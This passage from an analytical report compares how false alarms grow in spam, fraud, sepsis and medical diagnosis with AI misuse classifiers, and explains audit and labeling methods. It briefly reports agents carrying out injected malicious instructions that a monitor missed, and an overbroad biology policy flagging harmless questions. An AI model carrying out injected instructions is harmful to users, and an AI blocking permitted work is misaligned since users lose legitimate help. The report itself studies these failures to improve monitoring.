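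The researchers counted alerts without checking which were wrong, and COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, so the false-positive rate may not have doubled. Still, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital considered the alerts unreliable enough to turn the model off in April 2020. A change in the hospital's patients had made the model unusable within weeks, even though neither the developer nor the hospital had lowered the alert threshold.

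### Spam filters and card fraud

Spam filtering is the best-known case of false positives becoming rarer. In 1998, Pantel and Lin published a filter that caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), the programmer Paul Graham reported that his filter caught 99.5% of spam with a false-positive rate below 0.03%. Google said in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail in Gmail ended up in the spam folder.

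These figures come from different filters tested on different mail. Graham used his own messages, which are easier for a filter to learn than the mail of many people, and outsiders can't check Google's figure. The numbers suggest that filters improved greatly, but they don't show that any single filter's false-positive rate fell every year.

Frequent, easy feedback on both kinds of error made the improvement possible. Recipients can report spam that reaches the inbox, and a wanted message that was filtered by mistake is usually still in the spam folder, where they can correct the error with one click. They know which messages they wanted and are affected by both kinds of error. A provider with millions of users gets a constant supply of new labels as spammers change their methods. The feedback is incomplete because many people rarely look in the spam folder.

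Spam filtering also differed from banking in that false positives were the more serious error. Graham considered losing a legitimate message much worse than receiving an extra spam message, so he counted each word in legitimate mail twice to make the filter less likely to block it.

Banks that screen card payments have a similar advantage because customers usually report fraudulent charges within weeks and can often confirm by text message that a blocked payment was genuine. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues used such records to build a new classifier for a large bank (*Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, 2018). On 1.85 million payments not used in training, it produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system. This is a single comparison and doesn't show a trend. It was possible only because the bank knew which payments had been fraudulent. The same bank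 would rarely learn whether a customer it reported for money laundering was guilty.

### Conditions that go with growth

The systems differ most in who pays for each kind of error and how soon anyone discovers it.

| System | Who pays for a miss | Who pays for a false alarm | When errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports | The public, and the bank if it is fined | Investigators and the innocent customer; the bank pays only to write the report | Seldom |
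| Child abuse material | Children, and the company if it is fined | NCMEC, police and anyone wrongly reported | After months, if at all |
| Security alerts | The organization | The organization's analysts | Harmless alerts quickly, missed break-ins late or never |
| Sepsis alerts | The patient | Nurses and doctors, and patients who get unnecessary treatment | Within days |
| Spam filters | The recipient | The recipient | Within seconds for a miss, days or never for a false alarm |

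Unequal penalties are the most convincing explanation for the growth in bank reports. Takáts's model shows why a sensible bank would report more, and a company's lawyers would presumably reach the same conclusion on their own. Amazon's threshold for training data followed the same logic. But an unequal penalty alone explains only why a company flags too much. For the number of flags to keep growing, the penalty has to increase, reports have to become cheaper to file, or the company has to learn gradually how much reporting keeps it safe.

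Slow feedback lets errors persist because nobody can identify them, but it does not push the threshold in either direction. In the dot experiments, people without feedback widened their definition of a target when targets became rare. Reviewers of bank alerts also get little feedback. Hospitals had comparatively good feedback, and Michigan turned its model off within weeks.

Rising volume doesn't necessarily make flags less reliable. Spam filters improved while the amount of email grew enormously, and the extra email gave them more labeled examples to learn from. Rising volume does more harm where people have to check every alert, because a team that doesn't grow has less time for each one and makes more mistakes.

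These conditions tend to occur together, so five systems are too few to show how much each contributes, and the sepsis alerts rose without any of them. An AI developer faces pressures in both directions. It loses customers if it blocks too many harmless requests, so false alarms cost it money more directly than they cost a bank. It also hears complaints about false alarms quickly, while most missed misuse is never discovered. But a miss that is discovered can be very expensive, as the suspension of Fable 5 was for Anthropic.

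## Medical and psychiatric categories that widened over time

Medicine has the longest record of concept expansion, the widening of a category either in its rules or in how reviewers apply them. This record is hard to interpret because at least five changes can make a diagnosis more common.

| Change | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| More disease | A pollutant causes more cancers | Severe cases and deaths rise too |
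| More testing | Clinics scan people who have no symptoms | Mild cases rise most where testing is most common |
| A lower threshold | A lower blood-pressure reading counts as disease | A jump on the date of the change, among people just below the old threshold |
| A rewritten definition | A manual adds symptoms or drops an exclusion | A jump after the new edition, among people with the added features |
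| More willing clinicians | A doctor diagnoses a borderline child whom he would once have sent home | Different verdicts on the same records |

A diagnosis can also be correct and still not help the patient, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The International Agency for Research on Cancer applies the term to tumors that are very unlikely to cause symptoms or death during a person's lifetime, according to ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic*. A false positive is an incorrect diagnosis, as when a pathologist mistakes a harmless lump for cancer. A second pathologist who examines the same tissue may catch that mistake, but won't detect overdiagnosis this way, because an overdiagnosed tumor really is cancer.

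### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer-screening program in 1999. The program did not cover the thyroid, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered to scan it for another $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold in about two decades while the death rate stayed level. In The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, Welch explains that the scan was easy to sell and that the resulting biopsies brought in more money.

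In *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients from 1999, 2005 and 2008. Thyroid cancer incidence rose 6.4-fold between 1999 and 2008, and tumors under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase. Median tumor size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. Screening found 15% of the cancers in 1999 and 56% in 2008. Tumors of at least 30 mm that doctors found because a patient had symptoms did not increase.

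*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that richer Koreans had more thyroid screening and more thyroid cancer diagnoses, but that low-income Koreans had a higher death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, the comparison conditions, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths. One would expect this pattern if richer people's additional thyroid cancer diagnoses came from more screening rather than more disease.

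False alarms in the ordinary sense also seem to have become more common among the lumps that doctors considered suspicious enough for a needle biopsy. South Korean doctors diagnosed 36.5 thyroid cancers per 100 biopsies in 2004 but only 25.1 in 2011, according to insurance data cited by Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021) in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*. If each biopsy was for a different patient, the share that found no cancer rose from about 64% to 75%. Oh and colleagues suggest that screening had already found some of the undiagnosed cancers, leaving fewer to find. Doctors may also have begun to biopsy lumps that looked less suspicious.

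Nearly all the diagnosed patients were treated, and about two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed, which meant taking replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a shortage of the hormone that regulates calcium, and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord. Patients whose tumors would never have caused symptoms were exposed to these harms without any benefit.

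### What a flat death rate can prove

Suppose a country finds 100 thyroid cancers a year, and ten of them are fatal. Twenty years later it finds 1,500 a year, and ten are still fatal. If the disease had become 15 times as common and stayed as deadly, 150 people would die each year. If screening had caught many dangerous cancers early enough to cure them, fewer than ten would die. The simplest explanation is that almost none of the additional 1,400 cancers would have killed anyone.

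Death rates are useful evidence because they don't depend on how hard doctors look for small tumors. Treatment that improved at the same pace could still hide a real increase, but to hide a 15-fold increase, it would have to cut the share of fatal cases from 10% to 0.7%. Park and colleagues note that thyroid treatment did not improve substantially.

A small real increase is much harder to rule out. If the number of dangerous cancers rose by a quarter, and earlier detection or better surgery prevented a fifth of the deaths, the number of deaths would stay the same. Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, list other complications, including an aging population, changes in classification and lead time. Lead time, the interval by which screening brings a diagnosis forward, can raise the number of cases for some years even if every cancer would eventually have caused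 symptoms. They also point out that tumors larger than 4 cm have become more common in some data, which better detection of small tumors would not explain. In Korea, however, Park and colleagues found no such rise among large tumors that caused symptoms.

Oh and colleagues found that Korean mortality began to decline in 2002 among men and 2004 among women. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body started to decline in 2010, and less advanced ones followed in 2012. They see this order as a possible sign that screening caught some cancers before they spread. Screening may therefore have saved some lives while also leading to a great many unnecessary operations.

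The death rate also doesn't show which patients had an unnecessary operation. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that overdiagnosis accounts for 50% to 90% of thyroid cancers in women in high-income countries, but no doctor can tell a particular woman whether her cancer was overdiagnosed.

### The fall after 2012

A group of Korean doctors appealed to the public in print and on television to stop having thyroid scans if they had no symptoms. Surgeons performed 35% fewer thyroid operations the following year, according to MDedge's *Thyroid cancer overdiagnosis reaches beyond affluent regions*. However, diagnoses had already begun to fall. Oh and colleagues date the peak to 2012, when incidence was ten times its 1999 level, and the wide public debate to 2014. They suspect the fall started with a 2010 Korean guideline that advised against needle biopsies of lumps under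 5 mm unless there were other signs of cancer. The definition of thyroid cancer had not changed, but doctors now had a higher threshold for investigating lumps.

The decline may have gone too far. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, measured thyroid cancer deaths among people diagnosed in each year, rather than in the whole population. Deaths per 1,000 person-years of follow-up fell from 1.94 among those diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for 2013, then rose to 2.70 for 2018. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors have begun to overlook high-risk patients.

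Some of that rise is expected, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumors, the remaining patients are sicker on average. Between 2012 and 2015, incidence fell from 91.9 to 50.6 per 100,000. If none of the missing patients would have died of the disease, their absence alone would multiply the death rate among patients by 1.8, but the observed increase was 3.6-fold. Shorter follow-up may account for part of the rest, because people diagnosed in 2018 were followed for at most two years, and patients whose cancer is already advanced tend to die early. Counting only deaths within a year of diagnosis gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, patients diagnosed from 2015 to 2018 did worse than those diagnosed from 2012 to 2014 but about as badly as those diagnosed from 2005 to 2011. This looks more like a return to the earlier mix of patients than a new failure to find dangerous cancers,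 though Kim and colleagues had no data on tumor stage to settle the question.

### Autism

Autism has no equivalent of the death rate, so researchers have to estimate how much of the increase comes from changes in diagnosis. The DSM, the American psychiatric manual, first included formal criteria for autism in its third edition, in 1980. *Increasing Prevalence, Changes in Diagnostic Criteria, and Nutritional Risk Factors* describes revisions in 1987, 1994, 2000 and 2013, which changed the age by which symptoms had to appear, the number of symptoms required and the conditions that counted. The 1994 edition added Asperger's syndrome. American surveillance sites identified autism in 6.7 of every 1,000 children in 2000 and 18.5 in 2016, according to *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*.

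In *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion*, King and Bearman reviewed the records of 7,003 clients of the California Department of Developmental Services to find people whose diagnosis had changed. Some clients with an intellectual disability later received autism as an additional diagnosis (accretion), while for others autism replaced the earlier diagnosis (substitution). They estimated that these two changes accounted for 26.4% of the growth in California's autism caseload between 1992 and 2005. People were also more likely to acquire an autism diagnosis in years when the criteria or the state's guidelines changed.

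The method counts only people who already had another diagnosis. The 26.4% excludes children whom doctors diagnosed with autism at the first visit in 2005 but would have considered shy and healthy in 1992, so the true share due to wider diagnosis is probably higher.

*Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* reports that Hansen and colleagues, using Danish national registers, attributed about 60% of the increase in recorded autism cases to changes in reporting practices. Such changes can be purely administrative. If a hospital register begins to include outpatients, for instance, the number of recorded cases jumps even if doctors diagnose patients as they did before. The Danish and Californian shares therefore can't be added together or treated as competing estimates of the same quantity. The remainder in either study isn't necessarily a real increase in autism, because awareness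 and access to services also changed.

Another analysis of California data shows how much such shares depend on the way they are calculated. Recorded autism rose seven- to eightfold between children born in 1990 and those born in 2003. *A comparison of temporal trends in United States autism prevalence* quotes estimates that new criteria multiplied the number of cases by 2.2, the inclusion of milder cases by 1.56, and earlier diagnosis by 1.24. Together these give a 4.2-fold rise. The paper divides 4.2 by eight and by seven to conclude that 52% to 60% of the increase may be an artifact.

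However, dividing a sevenfold rise by a 4.2-fold rise leaves a 1.7-fold rise, and dividing an eightfold rise by the same amount leaves a 1.9-fold rise. Autism would therefore still have become 70% to 90% more common with no change in diagnosis. When the effects of several causes multiply, the increase can't be divided into unique percentage shares. For example, if two causes each double the number of cases, together they raise 100 cases to 400. Removing either cause would prevent 200 of the 300 additional cases, so each appears to explain two-thirds of the increase.

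The factors are also uncertain. The 1.56 was a worst case, and the true value might be close to 1, which would leave a 2.6- to 2.9-fold rise unexplained. The 2.2 came from a Finnish comparison of the 1994 criteria with the original description of autism, not with the criteria doctors used just before 1994.

Few of the additional autism diagnoses seem to be false positives by the criteria of their time. *Rate of first recorded diagnosis of autism and other pervasive developmental disorders* (Smeeth, Cook and colleagues, 2004) found rising rates in British general practice, but a review of records found that more than 90% of the diagnoses were likely to be correct. *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion* cites Simonoff's conclusion that there is no evidence of diagnoses in people without significant impairment. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* argues that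 standards have drifted, citing growth in diagnoses of adults and people with milder difficulties, but concedes that this is hard to show directly. The same growth would occur if doctors had previously missed these people.

### Thresholds and the panels that set them

Changing one threshold can immediately widen a diagnostic category. In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of American adults classified as having the condition from about 32% to 46%, or roughly 31 million more people, even though their blood pressure had not changed.

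The number of new patients was so large because many people had readings between the old and new thresholds. If the upper blood pressure reading followed a bell curve with an average of 125 and a standard deviation of 17 (invented figures), 19% of adults would be above 140 and 38% above 130. The new patients met the new definition, so they were not false positives. Whether they were overdiagnosed depends on whether treatment or advice helped them. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* acknowledges that earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure can lead people to change their habits in time.

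In 2003, an earlier panel had already created the category of "pre-hypertension" for people just below the old threshold, because they had a higher risk of later complications. Fourteen years later, the new threshold reclassified many of them as having hypertension.

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, checked whether panels usually move in this direction. They took the most recent publications that changed the definition or diagnosis of 14 conditions common in the United States, 16 publications in all. Ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of five was unclear. Panels widened definitions in three ways:

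- They created a "pre-disease," as with blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease.
- They lowered a threshold or dropped a restriction. For example, psychiatrists removed the rule that generally kept recently bereaved people from being diagnosed with depression.
- They adopted earlier or more sensitive tests, as with heart attacks and multiple sclerosis.

None of the publications included a rigorous assessment of the harm a wider definition might do. Only six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms, and they did so briefly. The panels gave respectable reasons for their changes, such as new evidence about risk or the need for uniform criteria in research.

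Many panel members also had financial ties to companies that stood to gain. In the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had ties to industry, and 12 of the panels had a chair or lead author with such ties. Three makers of blood-pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 panel members who created the category of pre-hypertension.

The study can't establish that financial ties caused the widening, because hardly any panels were free of them and could serve as a comparison. In the one panel that narrowed its definition, for anemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties. Specialists may widen definitions simply because of which errors they see. A heart specialist, for example, regularly meets patients whose disease should have been caught earlier, but rarely learns that a patient didn't need the diagnosis.

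### Concept creep

Similar widening occurs outside medicine, and without a panel. The psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual expansion of ideas about harm "concept creep", and his original examples were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* explains that he thought such concepts expand outward to new kinds of behavior (horizontal creep) and downward to milder cases (vertical creep).

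In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" to mean children intentionally and repeatedly attacking someone weaker. The word has since spread to adults at work, exclusion from a group and messages sent online. It has also spread to less severe behavior, including acts that are unintentional, happen only once or target an equal. A manager who once left a colleague off an invitation by mistake would not have been a bully under the old definition, but he might be under the broadest current use.

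If "anxiety" and "depression" had come to include milder experiences, the words that appear near them should have become less severe on average. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* tested this in psychology abstracts and general American texts from 1970 to 2018 and found that the nearby words had become more severe, possibly because people increasingly discuss both as illnesses. This is evidence against the two words having expanded to milder cases, but the method is indirect. A writer who describes ordinary worry in clinical language would raise the measured severity even while applying "anxiety" to a milder case.

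Haslam's account doesn't settle whether widening a concept makes it worse. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* contrasts two interpretations. Societies may be becoming oversensitive and encouraging people to see themselves as victims, or they may finally be noticing harm they used to ignore or tolerate. Online intimidation could hardly have been part of the definition of bullying in the 1970s, but leaving it out today would be an error. The new cases are false positives if judged by the old definition, but the new definition implies that the old records missed many cases. Counting cases can't show which definition is better, because that depends on whether the people now included suffer the same kind of harm and whether the label helps them.

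Prevalence-induced concept change may be one cause of concept creep, since life in Western societies appears to be getting safer. In the experiments, however, the effect appeared within a single session, while concept creep takes decades.

### A cancer that stopped being cancer

Medical categories sometimes narrow. Until 2016, pathologists classified a certain thyroid tumor that had stayed inside its capsule as a form of papillary cancer. A group led by Nikiforov then renamed it "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features" (NIFTP) to remove the word "cancer" from the diagnosis. According to *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with Papillary-Like Nuclear Features*, they hoped to spare patients unnecessary treatment and the fear the word causes.

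Evidence about outcomes made the change possible. *Preoperative prediction of non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features* reports that the group found no recurrences among 109 patients with such tumors in 10 to 26 years of follow-up. With only 109 patients, the true recurrence rate could still be almost 3%. Surgeons had also removed these tumors, so the evidence can't show what would have happened if they had left them in place.

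The new category is narrow, with six criteria, including no invasion of the capsule or blood vessels. Doctors can make the diagnosis only after surgery, because a pathologist has to examine the whole capsule, which a needle biopsy can't provide. The new name can therefore spare patients a second operation, radioactive iodine treatment and years of worry, but not the first operation.

NIFTP also turned out to be less common than the group had expected. A later meta-analysis found that it made up 9.1% of papillary thyroid cancers, according to *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment*. The share is lower in Asia, probably because pathologists there apply the criteria differently, even though the criteria are exact.

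The change has lasted. The World Health Organization included NIFTP among low-risk tumors in its 2022 classification, and *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm* reports that American guidelines support conservative treatment when the tumor occurs alone. But the change has made thyroid cancer statistics harder to compare. Papillary cancers make up 85% to 90% of thyroid cancers, so reclassifying 9.1% of them lowers the recorded total by about 8%, even though just as many tumors occur.

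Researchers needed more than a decade of follow-up to justify narrowing this category. A panel can widen a definition as soon as a study links a milder condition to later illness, but narrowing it requires evidence that patients come to no harm without the label. Doctors are understandably reluctant to test this by withholding treatment.

### What carries over to AI misuse policies

Misuse classifiers can overdiagnose too. When Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5 covered nearly all of biology, a flag on a student's harmless question could be correct under the policy even though it protected nobody. Another reviewer applying the same policy would have upheld the flag, so a developer that counts only departures from the policy as errors will never find such cases.

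In both fields, unnecessary interventions also look like successes. A patient who has a harmless tumor removed and lives to 90 seems to have been saved by early detection, just as the developer seems to have stopped an attacker in time when a banned user never attacks anyone.

AI developers have no measure as good as the death rate to correct that impression. Deaths from thyroid cancer are recorded whether or not a clinic offers scans, but nobody keeps a complete count of attacks planned with a chatbot. For the most serious misuse, such as biological weapons, the number of successful attacks may be zero both before and after a classifier becomes stricter, which is almost no evidence of whether the additional flags were needed. Common offenses such as fraud have victims who can report them, so outside figures might provide a rough check on classifiers for those offenses.

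Medicine and AI misuse detection differ more in their commercial incentives. A Korean clinic earned money from every scan, and a drug company gains customers when a panel widens the definition of a disease, but an AI developer can lose customers by flagging too much. Some patients also want a diagnosis because it gives them access to services or explains their difficulties, while users have no similar reason to want a misuse flag. These differences should make misuse categories less likely to widen than medical ones, unless developers' fear of missing serious misuse outweighs them.

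Concept creep could directly affect misuse policies, because many of them prohibit harassment, abuse or hate. Even if a developer never rewords such a rule, reviewers can apply it more broadly over time if they read "harassment" in its current, broader sense. The same could happen when a developer uses a newer language model to generate training examples from an old rule. A ban on help with a named list of pathogens is less likely to widen in this way.

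Developers can also narrow their categories much faster than doctors can. Anthropic narrowed the biology rules for Fable 5 within two months of launch, without waiting for 26 years of follow-up. Because it moved so quickly, the company could check the new rules against test requests and experts' opinions but not against what users went on to do.

A developer who has kept an old classifier can run it on today's requests and see exactly which ones it would have flagged. If the classifier is an activation probe, the developer also needs the old model. Medical researchers can't make the same comparison. King and Bearman had to estimate from case files how much of California's autism caseload came from new diagnostic habits, because nobody could bring back the clinicians of 1992 to examine the children of 2005. Human reviewers can't repeat their old judgments either, because they can reread last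 year's policy but can't forget the cases they have seen since.

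## How to measure false-positive growth and find its cause

A developer who runs last year's classifier on today's requests needs a measure to compare it with the current version, but many common measures change with the share of requests that are misuse. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains that recall and the false-positive rate do not, because recall depends only on harmful items and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Precision, accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) do change, because they depend on both groups.

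The table adds F1 and accuracy to the earlier example of a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Base rate | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 47% | 62% | 99.89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 8% | 15% | 99.90% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but its F1 falls from 95% to 15% while its accuracy improves. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) reports a similar drop in F1 on simulated data as the base rate fell from 50% to 0.1%. Measures restated for a fixed base rate stayed nearly level. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), averaging precision over several harm categories solves the problem only if each category's precision is also restated for a common base rate.

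F1 can even show an improvement that doesn't exist. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a new method for predicting diabetes seemed to raise F1 by 0.089 in a population where the disease was more common than in the training data. The gain disappeared when the older method's threshold was also chosen on the training population.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a better number to track, but it stays constant only under pure label shift. Suppose a detector catches 95% of one kind of attack and 20% of another. If the first kind makes up 80% of attacks and the second makes up the rest, overall recall is 80%. If those shares are reversed, recall falls to 35%, although the detector is no worse at either kind. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each family of attacks.

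AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate either, but it can't replace recall at the threshold in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested activation monitors on AI agents that had read malicious instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent carried out the attack.

A developer who has only precision figures can adjust them to a common base rate. Suppose precision was 47% in spring, when one session in 1,000 was harmful, and 20% in autumn, when one in 2,000 was harmful.

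1. Convert autumn's precision to odds. A precision of 20% is 1 to 4, or 0.25.
2. Divide by the odds of harm before any flag, 1 to 1,999. The result, about 500, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds.
3. Multiply by the spring odds, 1 to 999. This gives odds of about 0.5, or a precision of 33%.

Even at the spring base rate, precision would have dropped from 47% to 33%, so rarer misuse explains only part of the fall. The traffic, the classifier or the reviewers must have changed too. This calculation requires the base rate in both seasons, and measuring it usually takes an audit.

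### An audit with 5,500 labels

Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a month and its classifier flags 8,000 of them. The developer randomly samples sessions from three groups and asks reviewers to label them under the written policy.

| Group | Sessions | Labeled | Weight | Labeled harmful | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 500 | 16 | 190 | 3,040 | 4,960 |
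| Unflagged, highest scores | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Other unflagged | 9,892,000 | 3,000 | 3,297 | 0 | 0 | 9,892,000 |

Each label's weight is the number of sessions it stands for. The weights correct for the developer's deliberate choice to label a larger share of suspicious sessions than of others. The classifier's scores only sort sessions into groups, so they don't have to be accurate. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for a similar design, the estimate is valid because the developer draws sessions at random within each group and weights the results.

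The estimated false-positive rate is 4,960 ÷ 9,994,960, or 0.050%. Reviewers found 62% of the labeled flags to be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57.7% to 66.3%. That interval puts the number of false positives between 4,620 and 5,300 and the rate between 0.046% and 0.053%.

Nearly all of that information comes from the 500 labeled flags. Almost all sessions are harmless, so the developer already knows the denominator and only has to find out how many flags are wrong.

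Recall is much less certain than the false-positive rate. The audit's estimate is 3,040 ÷ 5,040, or 60%. But finding no misuse in 3,000 sessions is compatible with a misuse rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, the last group would contain almost 9,900 more missed sessions, and recall would be only 20%. The false-positive rate would still be 0.050%.

A developer who labeled sessions at random, without separating the flagged ones, would need far more labels. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value takes about 192,000 labeled harmless sessions, and measuring it to within a tenth takes about 768,000. Matching the audit's interval would take 1.6 million. The same numbers apply to a test set of known harmless prompts. A set of 1,000 will usually produce no false positives at this rate, so it can't show whether the rate has doubled.

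Pinterest measures policy violations with a more flexible version of this design. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views and a risk score. A small constant gives every item some chance. At the same labeling budget, the share of violations in this sample was 6 to 11 times the share in a sample based on views alone.

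Relying too heavily on the risk score can widen the interval around the estimate. In a simulation, the strongest weighting made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. The few violations with low scores then get such large weights that finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate substantially.

A general audit may include too few flags from small groups of users. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that collecting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of a population may require screening about 25,000. A developer who suspects that biologists receive more false positives should therefore sample extra flags from biology sessions.

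Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied 510 alarms from monitors of AI agents in four test settings. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, and their scores overlapped with those of real alarms, so reviewers can't save effort by examining only low-scoring ones. The researchers trained a separate model to put likely false alarms at the front of the review queue. The first 5% of the queue contained a third more false alarms than with the best competing method. This ordering helps reviewers clear false alarms sooner, but a sample from the front of the queue would overstate the share of alarms that are false.

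### When a language model does the labeling

Language models can label far more sessions than people can. At Pinterest, they cut the cost of labeling by more than 90%, according to Dobi and colleagues. But they also make mistakes, and the Rogan–Gladen correction, developed in 1978 for medical screening, adjusts for these:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here r is the labeler's recall and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose a language model labels 40.4% of the 8,000 flags harmful. On flags that people have also labeled, it labels 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones as harmful. The corrected harmful share is (40.4 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 38%.

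The correction works well when both categories are common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-ons for AI agents, it raised the estimated share of vulnerable add-ons only slightly, from 26.1% to 26.5%, because misses and false positives were nearly equal in number.

The formula that corrects for a labeler's errors works badly on traffic as a whole. If 0.05% of sessions are harmful, a labeler with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate will label about 0.145% as harmful, nearly three times the true share. The formula gives the true share only if the developer knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the developer estimated it at 0.15%, the formula would give a negative share of harmful sessions. Telling 0.1% and 0.15% apart takes at least 15,000 human labels on harmless sessions.

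*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative results to zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, avoids the problem by applying the correction only to reports that its classifier had already flagged, where true cases were common. A developer can do the same with flagged sessions. No formula can correct for a kind of misuse that the labeler misses completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of customer-service agents that reported no defects in one setting, so there was nothing to correct.

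Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of flags that are harmful without needing the language model's recall or false-positive rate. The developer takes the share that the model labels harmful across many flags and subtracts the model's average error on a random subset that people have labeled. If the model labels 40.4% of flags harmful, and its figure is 2.4 percentage points too high on the human-labeled subset, the estimate is 38%.

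Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived the variance of both methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Their formulas give the following results for this example, with 500 human labels and 7,500 flags labeled only by the model.

| Method | 95% interval for the share of harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 38% ± 4.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 38% ± 3.6 points |
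| Prediction-powered inference | 38% ± 3.0 points |

Prediction-powered inference is about as precise here as 1,000 human labels would be on their own. Chen and colleagues proved that it beats the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by r − f, which magnifies random errors, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the labeler is little better than chance. How many human labels prediction-powered inference saves depends on the labeler's quality. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a model that explains half of the variation in human labels reduces the number needed by roughly half.

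The method is less reliable for rare events, which is another reason to use it on flags and not on all traffic. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that, on one dataset with rare events, intervals from a related method contained the true value much less often than they should have. The human labels must also come from the same traffic as the flags. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that enlarging the calibration sample narrows the interval but doesn't make the sample representative.

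### What unlabeled traffic can show

Label-shift estimators can estimate the current base rate without new labels. Saerens and colleagues' method starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects every score for that estimate, and averages the corrected scores to get a new one. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. Shire and Kim also cite a method by Lipton and colleagues that works with any existing classifier. With two categories and yes-or-no flags, this method is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the classifier's old recall and false-positive rate.

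Both methods assume pure label shift, which is in doubt when false positives seem to be growing. In the audited service, the flag rate was 0.08%, recall was 60% and the false-positive rate was 0.05%, so the formula gives a base rate of 0.05%. Suppose harmless users then begin to write more like attackers, and the flag rate rises to 0.12%. The formula now gives a base rate of about 0.12%, and the developer would conclude that misuse had more than doubled, even though all the extra flags were false positives.

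Label-shift estimators are therefore useful for restating precision once an audit has shown that the false-positive rate is stable. They can't replace the audit.

### Separating traffic, classifier and reviewers

To find out why false positives have increased, a developer needs to change one thing at a time. This requires some preparation:

- Store a random sample of sessions from each quarter, and keep it out of all training data. A classifier that has trained on the sample will look better on it than on new traffic.
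- Keep every old classifier, with the model it reads if it is a probe, and every version of the labeling guidelines.
- Score the old and new sessions with both the old and the new classifier.
- Mix the flagged sessions together and remove dates, scores and earlier verdicts. Some reviewers then label them under the old guidelines and others under the new ones.

The table gives invented results.

| Traffic | Classifier | Guidelines | False positives per million sessions |
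|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 500 |
| New | Old | Old | 650 |
| Old | New | Old | 600 |
| New | New | Old | 800 |
| New | New | New | 720 |

The developer's records would show false positives rising from 500 to 720. Under the old guidelines, the rise would be from 500 to 800, but the stricter new guidelines count 80 of those 300 additional false positives as misuse.

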